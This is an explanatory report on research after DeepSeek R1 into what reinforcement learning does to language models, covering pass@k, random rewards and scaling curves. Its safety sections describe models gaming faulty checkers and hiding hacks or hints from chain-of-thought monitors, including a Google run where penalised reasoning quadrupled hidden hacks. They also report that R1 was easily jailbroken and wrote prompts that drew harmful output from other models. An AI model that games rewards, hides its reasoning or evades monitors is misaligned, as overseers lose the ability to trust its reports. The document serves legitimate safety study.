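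In a follow-up paper, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the gain on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points with 8 attempts to 1.2 points with 128, while the gain on recent programming problems was still 5 points with 128. The researchers attributed the smaller gain on AIME to its small range of possible answers. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12% of the time. Mathematics tests that allow many attempts therefore make the weaker model look better than it is, and programming tests are better evidence because guessing rarely works on them.

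*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual questions rather than just the total solved. During RL, the model began solving some questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others that the base model could solve, so the total hid the gains. Luck may account for some of this. A question that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256, and it could be solved in a second round without any training. But when the researchers trained the model only on the hardest group of questions, its total on difficult tests rose above the base model's, which luck on selected questions cannot explain.

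*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on questions that the base model solves only occasionally, where repeated attempts are most useful. The training method it proposes gets most of its advantage from preserving the model's ability to solve these questions.

Reliability and new ability are also harder to separate than the test implies. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a solution's chance of success falls exponentially with its length, because every step has to be right. At 80% reliability per step, a 50-step solution succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so a test with 256 attempts would almost never detect it. At 98% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. A model can therefore go from almost never solving a problem to solving it regularly just by making fewer errors per step.

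#### A fully controlled test

Experiments on Qwen or Llama cannot settle why the training method works, because nobody outside Alibaba or Meta knows exactly what data those models were pre-trained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue of Carnegie Mellon University avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems, using GRPO for the RL stage. They generated each problem from a diagram of quantities that depend on one another, so they could set its difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations and check every step with a program. They counted an attempt as correct only if the steps and the answer were right.

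The base model learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty and tested the resulting models with 128 attempts at each problem.

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved single-attempt accuracy and left pass@128 unchanged, whichever problems the researchers used for it.
- RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that difficulty and on harder ones with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%.
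- RL on much easier or much harder problems did not give the same consistent gains.

These results largely reconcile the two sides. Yue's group had tested standard mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, and so found that RL made models more reliable but gave them no new abilities. Studies that reported new abilities had mostly used unfamiliar tasks. RL appears to give a model new abilities only when the training questions are slightly harder than those it can answer reliably. DeepSeek published almost nothing about how it selected questions by difficulty, and this experiment suggests that this omission mattered more than leaving out the clip ratio.

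Another experiment put the same arithmetic in a different story and varied how much of that new setting the model had seen in pre-training. RL could not transfer the skill when simple examples from the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training text, but at 1% it could, even to the hardest problems. Adding mid-training, an extra stage of pre-training on material close to the RL questions, beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems with the same total computing.

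These models are far smaller than V3 and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the 1% threshold may not apply to V3. The experiment shows what RL can do under known conditions, but it cannot establish which of those conditions held for R1, because DeepSeek has not published V3's training text.

In autumn 2026, researchers were still trying to determine what RL changes inside a model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes the model's final output but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares several explanations on hard competition problems, and its subtitle attributes RL's contribution to "a few decisions the base model would not make". It also cites earlier 2026 work that recovered much of the gain from RL by starting a Qwen3 model's answer with a cue such as "Alright".

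### Rewards that carry no information

If RL mainly draws out existing ability, it might work even with a poor reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this idea in *Spurious Rewards*, a study from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the rule for which answers received a reward of 1. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on the 500-problem MATH test.

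| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement that rewarding correct answers did. The effect was largely confined to Qwen models; Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with uninformative rewards. The gains also shrank on AIME 2025, whose questions came out after the models' training data. There, rewards based on anything other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

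#### Where the gains came from

Part of the gain came from under-reporting what the model could do before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found this problem in most of them. In some, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when tested properly.

Liu's measurements support the same conclusion. Before any RL, the same Qwen model scored 69.0% on MATH without a prompt format and 49.4% with one. Training with random rewards raised the lower score to 70.8%, and training with correct rewards raised it to 78.5%, nearly ten points above the score without a format. By this comparison, random rewards taught the model little more than how to cope with the prompt.

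Shao, Li and colleagues offered another explanation. The Qwen model often wrote out its reasoning as computer code, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were uninformative. In a February 2026 revision, they traced this increase to GRPO's clip, which can strengthen behaviors that are already common.

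Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning or Memorization?* how random rewards strengthen a model's common habits. The rewards push a token's probability up and down equally often while it stays near its starting value. Once it has changed by more than a fraction ε of that value, usually 0.2, clipping removes any push that would move it further away, and only pushes back remain. A token that starts at 50% therefore stays roughly between 40% and 60%. As the DAPO group had noted, common tokens can't reach their upper limit, which for a token that starts at 85% would be 102%. Clipping can push such a token back up after a fall but never down after a rise, so it becomes more likely.

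If this account is right, it applies more to the replications than to R1. DeepSeek used an ε of 10, which makes the lower limit negative, so the push back up never happens.

#### Test questions in the training data

Wu's group, from Fudan University and two other institutions, thought that memorization explained more than habit did. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH test problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a set from May 2025, so it had almost certainly seen the MATH test during pre-training.

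The group then built a test from random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and repeated the RL runs. Rewarding accurate answers steadily improved the model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on longer expressions, and inverted rewards soon ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had seemed to work mainly because the earlier tests were contaminated.

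Two later studies dispute that this is the full explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and that the clip's effect is too small to explain the gains. It points instead to the strength of the starting model, since a model that is usually right gives fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, whose developers publish copies of the model saved throughout its training. The researchers compared a copy from the end of pre-training with one from shortly afterwards, when training on more focused material had begun. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards and tested them on newly generated problems, so neither memorization nor the quality of the answers could explain a difference. When the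 earlier copy had written the answers, it improved by 0.6 points on average and the later copy by 4.5.

The most prominent result from that experiment is a run in which the later copy rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but it was the best of 16 runs, and the average gain was small. Choosing the best run also requires knowing the right answers, so no one could have picked out that model using random rewards alone. The result is better evidence that some models have abilities that are easy to bring out than that random rewards are a useful way to do so.

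*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clip settings and models. The studies do agree that an experiment on Qwen2.5 and old mathematics tests can make almost any reward look effective. Nathan Lambert, who worked on both *Tulu 3* and *Spurious Rewards*, noted in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (Interconnects) that most papers on whether this kind of RL works had used Qwen2.5 models.

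### Predicting what more computing will buy

The experiments so far used modest runs, and a method that looks best in a small run may fall behind in a large one. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's GB200 processors to find out whether small runs can forecast large ones. They modelled the share of questions that a model answers correctly, *R*, as a curve that depends on the computing spent on RL, *C*:

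$$R_C = R_0 + (A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

*R₀* is the starting score and *A* is the score the method would approach with unlimited computing. *C_mid* is the amount of computing that yields half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 2, three times *C_mid* yields 90% of the possible gain, and ten times yields 99%.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, then let the run continue to 100,000. The scores closely followed the prediction. The same procedure worked on a larger mixture-of-experts model, which outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

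Khatri's group used the curves to sort the elements of published recipes by whether they raised the ceiling or only helped training reach it sooner. Most of the choices the replicators had focused on, such as length penalties and normalisation, mainly affected speed. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, because small rounding differences between the program that writes answers and the one that trains on them had been corrupting the updates. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress. The group's combined recipe had a higher ceiling than the versions of DAPO and DeepSeek's GRPO that the group tested.

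The curves describe performance on held-out questions from the same collection as the training questions, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted similar curves and extended two runs to nearly twice the computing. The forecasts held for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. A simpler curve, which assumed a constant gain for each tenfold increase in computing, overestimated performance later in the runs.

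*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the better a model predicted text after pre-training, the better it did after RL, and that this relationship became tighter with more RL compute. A laboratory could therefore use pre-training results to estimate how well a model will do after RL, which again suggests that much of the value lies in the base model.

Closed laboratories probably had similar curves already. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 showed accuracy rising steadily with more RL computing. Khatri and colleagues note that RL computing grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar amount between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. A company probably wouldn't commit that much computing without forecasts from smaller runs. No public document confirms that these companies had such forecasts, and any they had may have been cruder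 than the published ones.

This kind of secrecy hurt outsiders more than most other kinds did, because few of them could afford to rediscover the results themselves. Khatri's experiments would have cost over $800,000 even at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an older processor. Universities got the result because Meta paid for the computing and let its researchers publish.

### What the experiments needed from R1

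DeepSeek's release made some of these experiments possible, but others relied on methods and models that were already public.

| Experiment | Method it needed | Weights it needed | Possible before R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in V3's base model | R1-Zero's prompt | V3's base model and R1-Zero | No |
| Length bias in GRPO | GRPO formula, February 2024 | Any small base model | Yes |
| Pass@k comparison | RL directly on base models | Models from the open replications | Partly |
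| Random rewards | GRPO with rule-based rewards | Qwen2.5, Llama, OLMo 2 | Yes |
| Controlled pre-training | GRPO | None | Yes |
| Scaling curves | Several recipes from 2025 | An 8-billion-parameter model | Partly |

*Tulu 3* is the best evidence of what academics would have done if DeepSeek had not published its methods. It described RL with rule-based rewards in November 2024, with code and data, and the institute behind it later contributed to the random-reward study. Lambert's involvement in both suggests that this line of work would have gone ahead anyway, though perhaps with less urgency.

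But the Tulu recipe was poorly suited to most of these experiments, which tried to find out what RL does by itself. *Tulu 3* applies RL last, after supervised fine-tuning and a stage of training on comparisons between the model's own answers and those of other language models, so comparing the finished model with its base model mixes the effects of all three. R1-Zero was trained with RL directly from a base model, and Yue and colleagues used that design for their mathematics experiments because it isolates the effect of RL. The design was simple enough for anyone to have tried in 2024, but before R1-Zero nobody had shown publicly that it could produce a model near o1's level, so there was less reason to study it.

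The history of the pass@k result supports this. In February 2024, DeepSeek published GRPO and remarked that RL did not raise pass@k. When Yue's group studied the question 14 months later, they named only one other study that had observed the same decline, and they described it as limited in scope. Researchers had the formula and a hint of its limits for nearly a year before R1, but did little with either until they knew how well the method could work.

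## Safety research that used R1 and its training method

Safety researchers studied what RL does to a model besides improving its mathematics. They tested whether R1's chain of thought shows what influenced its answers, whether rule-based rewards teach models to raise their score without doing the intended task, and how easily R1 produces harmful material.

Much of this work involved no training at all, so it drew on R1's answers, written reasoning or weights but not on the recipe.

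### Harmful answers

Anyone who can send a model questions can test it for harmful answers. The long version of *DeepSeek-R1* rates the model's safety without its online filter as moderate. That rating is fair for direct questions, where R1 did about as badly as GPT-4o, but generous for jailbreaking, where R1 gave unsafe responses more than twice as often as V3 or GPT-4o.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a wide-ranging outside study led from Mila and McGill University in Canada, also found that R1 was more likely than V3 to give out harmful information. The study found that R1 was good at writing prompts that drew harmful responses from other models with safety training. A weakly protected model that anyone can download may therefore make better-protected models less safe.

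R1 and V3 share a base model, so the difference comes from later training or from the long reasoning itself. DeepSeek's published settings suggest one possible cause, which is that R1 had little RL on harmlessness. The last RL stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used its learned scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the final 400, to limit reward hacking, even though it had trained the harmlessness scorer on 106,000 labelled examples.

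Long reasoning may also be a cause. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites research in which models sometimes reasoned their way towards harmful output, and assessments of R1 that found worrying material in the chain of thought although the final answer looked harmless. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to repeat the last training stage with more safety training. That would require a great deal of computing power and replacements for the scorers that DeepSeek never released.

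None of these tests needed DeepSeek's published training method, though the method helps to explain their results. The released weights helped by letting outsiders test R1 without any filter, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with o1.

### Whether the chain of thought reports what drove the answer

OpenAI justified hiding o1's reasoning from users partly by saying that its staff could monitor it. Monitoring is useful only if the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. Nobody can observe a model's full internal process, so researchers test a narrower case in which they know one cause of the answer.

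Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU twice. The second time they added a cue that pointed to a particular option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favored it. If the model switched to that option, a second model judged whether the reasoning described the cue's influence. Repeating the cue was not enough. The measure is

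$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

When the cue was the professor's opinion, R1 acknowledged it 59% of the time and V3 7%. Rates were lower for the other cues. The table compares R1 with the best ordinary model (one without reasoning training) for each cue.

| Cue | R1 (%) | Best ordinary model (%) |
|---|---|---|
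| A professor's opinion | 59 | 13 |
| A long argument for one option | 34 | 2 |
| A black square beside one option | 25 | 3 |
| An answer that the model supposedly gave earlier | 6 | 0 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | near 0 | near 0 |

When a user doubted an answer, which was the case closest to everyday use, R1 did no better than ordinary models. The rates may be slightly too low, because models changed 1% to 5% of their answers for no apparent reason, and in those cases there was no influence for the reasoning to mention.

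#### The same model with three different scores

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, its researchers added six kinds of hint to MMLU and GPQA questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

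Young then repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. For each of 498 questions, he chose a wrong answer at random and pointed the model to it in six ways:

- an expert's opinion
- a claim that the model had chosen it before
- its position among the options
- a tag that looked like part of an answer key
- a note about what the automatic grader expected
- a statement that someone had obtained the answer without authorization

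He ran 41,832 tests in all. R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the cases where it had changed the answer.

The gap between 39% and 74.8% is large for two tests of the same model. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than Anthropic's and that his judge accepted looser acknowledgments. He also accessed R1 through an online service, which might have been running an updated version.

The choice of judge can change the result by 20 points. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, but he also classified the responses with a keyword search, followed by a vote of three other models on unclear cases. The second method put R1 at 94.8%. It also changed the ranking of the 12 models, moving Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B from seventh under Claude to first.

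A single faithfulness percentage is therefore weak evidence about R1. The comparison between R1 and V3 is stronger because Chua and Evans used the same cues and judge for both, and a 52-point gap is hard to explain by the judge's strictness. The type of hint had a similar effect in both studies. In Young's test, models acknowledged the hint 35.5% of the time when it was an answer they had supposedly given before, and 79.4% of the time when it was unauthorized information. Monitoring the chain of thought may therefore catch open rule-breaking more often than a tendency to go along with the conversation.

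Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hints. Across the 12 models, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained such words, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. The figures were 95.5% and 72.5% for R1, and 93.0% and zero for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. A keyword search is crude, since a model can mention a professor without saying that the professor's opinion mattered. But the difference is so large that people who see only a model's answers must miss most of the evidence, as they did with o1.

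#### How much these tests owed to R1

Chua and Evans also tested two reasoning models that came out before R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, so they could have run their test without R1. Both models also acknowledged the professor's opinion more often than ordinary models did, Gemini 68% of the time and QwQ 47%.

Marjanović and colleagues nevertheless call R1 the first highly capable reasoning model to give access to its thoughts, and they write that OpenAI's secrecy had kept the wider research community from studying reasoning more deeply. The claim that R1 was first depends on its capability, since earlier models had also shown their reasoning. Findings about those models left open whether a model as good as o1 would behave the same way.

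The comparison was cleaner for DeepSeek's models because the company's documents state that R1 and V3 have the same base model. Chua and Evans could only suspect that the two Gemini models shared one.

The published training method also suggested an explanation. DeepSeek had rewarded R1 mainly for correct final answers, while developers usually train ordinary assistants with a learned scorer that rates the whole response. Such a scorer cannot detect that a cue changed the answer, so it may score a mention of the cue as an error. Chua and Evans tested this by having GPT-4o score pairs of responses, one that acknowledged the cue and one that did not, and GPT-4o strongly preferred those that did not.

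The evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for scorers that companies keep private. R1 is also an imperfect example of a model trained on answers alone, because DeepSeek's harmlessness scorer rated the reasoning too. R1-Zero, which had no learned scorer, would be a better test.

#### The structure of R1's reasoning

Marjanović and colleagues examined R1's chains of thought. R1 usually defines the problem, breaks it down and reaches a provisional answer, then reconsiders the problem several times before finishing. Many of these later rounds repeat ideas it has already considered, a pattern the researchers call rumination. Each mathematics problem had a best range of reasoning length, and accuracy fell substantially when R1 reasoned for longer. R1 could not keep to a length limit stated in the prompt.

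Repetition makes R1's reasoning harder to monitor, because a reader has to search for the few passages that matter. R1 also tended to follow false information in a prompt when it was relevant to the task, even after writing in its reasoning that the information contradicted what it had learned in training. In such cases, a monitor can find a warning in the chain of thought that may be missing from the final answer.

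The group later looked at two other models with visible reasoning, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Like R1, both did best when their reasoning was within a certain range of lengths. Qwen3 reasoned much like R1, but gpt-oss followed a very different pattern. Conclusions about how R1 reasons may therefore not hold for other companies' models, especially those that have never shown their reasoning.

### Inside the distilled models

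R1 is too large for most university groups to study in detail, so interpretability researchers, who try to understand how models work internally, often used DeepSeek's distilled models instead.

#### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences in a chain of thought that most affect the final answer. They used DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They collected one right and one wrong solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences.

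For a given sentence *S*, they had the model continue from that point 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times without it. In the second case, they kept only the runs where the model had written something with a different meaning instead. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the resulting final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid \text{a different sentence})\ \|\ p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

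For example, suppose there are only two possible answers. If the model gives the right one 40% of the time without the sentence and 80% of the time with it, the importance is about 0.38. If the figures are 40% and 45%, it is about 0.005.

An older technique stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. By that measure, calculations matter most, since the model often cannot answer until it has done them. Bogdan's group found that planning sentences and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, mattered more. Many calculations merely carry out a plan the model has already chosen.

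In one example, the problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. A calculation that follows the model's first plan can give the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct.

The researchers checked their result in two ways that required the weights. First, they found that some of the model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, concentrate on a few sentences, mostly planning, doubting and checking sentences. Disabling these heads hurt accuracy more than disabling random heads. Second, they blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results agreed with those from the repeated runs in 19 of 20 solutions, but the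 average correlation was only 0.20.

If the finding generalizes, a monitor could save effort by concentrating on sentences where the model plans or changes direction. But the evidence comes mainly from 20 solutions to mathematics problems, and a model that games a test or misleads a user may do so in other kinds of sentences.

#### Turning a habit up or down

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, changed the reasoning of three distilled models directly. They collected answers to 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the passages in which the model expressed uncertainty, tested an example or abandoned an approach. For each habit *c*, they computed

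$$u_c = \text{mean activation in passages showing } c\ -\ \text{mean activation overall}$$

where the activations are the numbers that a layer of the model passes on while processing text. The result, called a steering vector, is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to the habit.

The researchers then added or subtracted each vector while the model worked on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector made the model change its approach more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The vector for expressing uncertainty worked the same way.

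The experiment suggests that a developer could adjust such habits without retraining the model. If the doubt expressed in a chain of thought can rise or fall while the question stays the same, readers have reason to be cautious about using it to judge whether the answer is right.

#### What the weights added

Outsiders could already examine one reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, but some of DeepSeek's distilled models were small enough to run on a single processor. Researchers could also compare each distilled model with the known model it started from. Bogdan's group made such a comparison and found that a distilled model's attention concentrates on particular sentences more than the corresponding Qwen model's does. Venhoff's group found that five distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per answer, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models.

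These studies describe the internal workings of models that copied R1's reasoning without any RL of their own, and R1 itself could work differently.

### Small training runs in which models learn to cheat

A model can exploit a rule-based reward too. A programming test may check too few cases, or a checker may accept an answer in the right form with the wrong content. If a correct answer and a hacked one both pass the checker, GRPO gives both a reward of 1 and the same advantage, so training reinforces them equally.

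*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measures the effect of applying GRPO with a faulty checker to models that supervised fine-tuning had already taught to produce both genuine answers and hacks. Each run used only 320 responses. The table gives the averages for one starting model over five runs.

| | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the checker accepted | 69.5 | 99.4 |
| Answers that were correct | 30.5 | 2.2 |
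| Accepted answers that were wrong | 56.2 | 97.8 |

A developer who watched only the checker would have seen near-perfect results while the model lost almost all of its ability to answer correctly. A model with a different mixture of starting examples deteriorated similarly, from 31.2% correct to 0.5%. However, more than half of the answers the checker accepted were already wrong before RL began. The experiment therefore shows how quickly GRPO spreads a hack the model already knows, but doesn't show how often a model would discover one by itself.

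*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) addresses how to detect reward hacking. A model that exploits a loophole can write plausible reasoning that never mentions it, so reading the text may not be enough. The paper's score, TRACE, is higher when a model needs less of its reasoning to pass the checker. A model that uses a shortcut can pass early, while one that solves the problem has to finish most of the work. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, the score rose sharply as the model began to exploit a loophole, but it fell for a model trained without hacking.

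Other researchers have worked on removing hacks after a model has learned them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests a way to confine what a model learns from hacking to one part of its network, which the developer can then remove. Its smallest experiments used SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, in six artificial settings. Each setting has a real task, a shortcut that lets the model cheat, and a monitor that misses some of the cheating.

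In one setting, the model has to sort a list, and the shortcut is to copy the list unsorted. The hack score is the number of positions where the answer matches the input, minus the number where a correct answer would match it. For the list 1, 3, 2, a correct sort leaves only the 1 in place, so a full copy scores two. The researchers can therefore measure hacking exactly, which is much harder when a model writes thousands of lines of code.

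*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies how reward hacks spread or die out when a model learns from many prompts at once. All its experiments ran on ordinary computer processors, without graphics processors, and its code and raw results are public. When the researchers reran half of one experiment with newer code, the results matched the originals to within one part in a hundred million.

#### What small runs can show

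These experiments take little compute to repeat, and the researchers know which answers are truly correct, but the runs differ greatly from the training of a leading model. R1-Zero trained on about 16,000 times as many answers as a run in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, and V3 has about 5,000 times as many parameters as SmolLM2-135M. Researchers also usually build in the loopholes that models exploit in small runs. A stronger model may find loopholes nobody anticipated, or may need them less because it can solve the task honestly. Small runs are therefore good evidence of how an algorithm responds to a faulty reward, but weak evidence of how often or how skilfully a leading model would cheat.

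These studies also depended less on DeepSeek's recipe than their timing might lead readers to assume. GRPO and rule-based rewards were both public before R1, and the main experiments in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* used RLOO, a different RL algorithm. A determined group could have done most of this work without R1. DeepSeek's release probably helped by making this the standard way to train open reasoning models, which gave researchers a stronger reason to look for its faults.

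### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Closed laboratories can study what happens in their own training runs, including mistakes that outsiders would not otherwise hear about. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a run in which Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

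During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The two sets of figures can be combined if the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 89 would have been mentioned in the reasoning and 11 would not. At the end there would have been 126 hacks, about 80 of them mentioned and 46 not. The penalty would have slightly reduced the number of hacks that a monitor could read about, while the number of hidden ones roughly quadrupled.

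In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the change in the first run. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because they have neither the model nor its training data.

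Anthropic's study of hints reported a related problem even when training did not penalize the reasoning. According to Young, when RL led models to exploit hints to gain reward, their chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Rewarding only the answer avoids one pressure to leave hacks out of the reasoning, but it does not ensure that the reasoning mentions them.

Google's result supports OpenAI's position that a company can rely on a model's chain of thought for monitoring only if it leaves that reasoning untrained. It also raises the possibility that the harmlessness scorer's pressure on R1's reasoning removed signs of harmful intent from the text without removing their cause. DeepSeek disclosed that pressure. Users of o1 had only OpenAI's account of how it treated the reasoning, and Google's accident shows that a company can apply such pressure unintentionally.

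The published method also lets outsiders test Google's finding. A university group could add a penalty on the reasoning to an open GRPO run, compare it with a run without the penalty, and publish both models. The comparison would show whether the effect appears in small models and which kinds of penalty cause it, but not how large it is in commercial training.

Tests for such problems may be developed long after a model is released. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually able to control what it writes in its chain of thought, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. Researchers who keep a copy of R1's weights can run any later test on exactly the same model, but they can test a closed model only as long as its developer offers it.

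## How DeepSeek arrived at a method OpenAI had kept private

DeepSeek's researchers may have worked out their method alone, followed clues that OpenAI gave away, or trained on text that OpenAI's models had written. All three could be partly true, and how much each contributed affects what R1 shows about secrecy. If DeepSeek found the method alone, hiding it delayed a capable rival only a little. But if DeepSeek copied, the leak was in OpenAI's product, and the release is weaker evidence of how easily others could rediscover the method.

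### The case for independent discovery

DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and it kept working in the same direction. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, written in the days after R1's release, reports a remark by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that teaching language models to reason through reinforcement learning had been a clear direction for some time and that DeepSeek's 2024 papers show the company pursuing it. The Allen Institute for AI had also arrived at rule-based rewards by November 2024, without help from DeepSeek's paper.

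In late January 2025 Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that its researchers had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew o1's method and could compare it with DeepSeek's paper, which almost nobody else commenting on R1 could do. He also had a commercial reason to belittle a rival, so his praise counts for more than a neutral observer's would.

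Chen could judge whether the two methods were similar, but he had not seen DeepSeek's internal research, so "independently" was either an inference or a courtesy. He wrote that DeepSeek had found "some" of OpenAI's ideas, but did not say which ones it had missed. His post also served OpenAI's interests by presenting OpenAI as having made the discovery first.

DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, but that does not show it had found its reasoning method by then. The February work brought only a modest gain on a small mathematics model. It did not show that a strong base model, rewarded by simple rules and allowed to write at length, would develop long reasoning and approach o1's performance. DeepSeek has not published the date of its first experiment of that kind. A dated log or draft from before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, would come close to settling whether DeepSeek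 found the method independently.

The timing doesn't show whether DeepSeek began before or after OpenAI's announcement. Training R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days of computing in all, so a company that already had the algorithm, the processors and a good base model could have begun in September and finished by January, with time for failures along the way. Second Thoughts guesses that DeepSeek started in earnest only after the announcement, which would leave it four months at most, but its author had no information about this.

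### What OpenAI gave away

Every competitor could learn from OpenAI's announcement that RL on chains of thought worked and kept improving with more computing. A few weeks before R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works." Hendrycks similarly argued that OpenAI's proof of concept contributed most to R1, because it led companies to form teams dedicated to replication. He estimated that a team that has the idea needs perhaps a few months to replicate it.

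Managers allocating scarce processors have to weigh the chance that a project will fail. Suppose a company thinks a $5 million line of research has a one-in-ten chance of producing a reasoning model. Its expected cost per success is $50 million. Once a rival has shown a working product, the company may raise its estimate to one in two, which lowers the expected cost to $10 million even though nobody has revealed any technical details.

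The technical details were much harder to guess, even though OpenAI published a good deal of material at launch. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* lists a post on the training method, posts on the two preview models, a safety report and user documentation. Readers still drew the wrong conclusions. Five days after the announcement, Ericsson (2024) quoted OpenAI's description of its RL algorithm in *what is o1; why is it a big deal?* and then proposed a training stage built around Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method that Go programs use. The model would learn from the reasoning that the search produced, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from playing against itself.

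Later in the debate, *o1 a technical primer* still considered four hypotheses, drawing on a 2024 talk by the computer scientists Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter. The hypotheses ranged from guess and check, in which the model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that turn out right, to a full search in the style of AlphaZero. DeepSeek's method is a form of guess and check, the simplest of the four. The idea was therefore already public, but OpenAI's announcement gave outsiders no reason to prefer it, and several groups spent the autumn on search.

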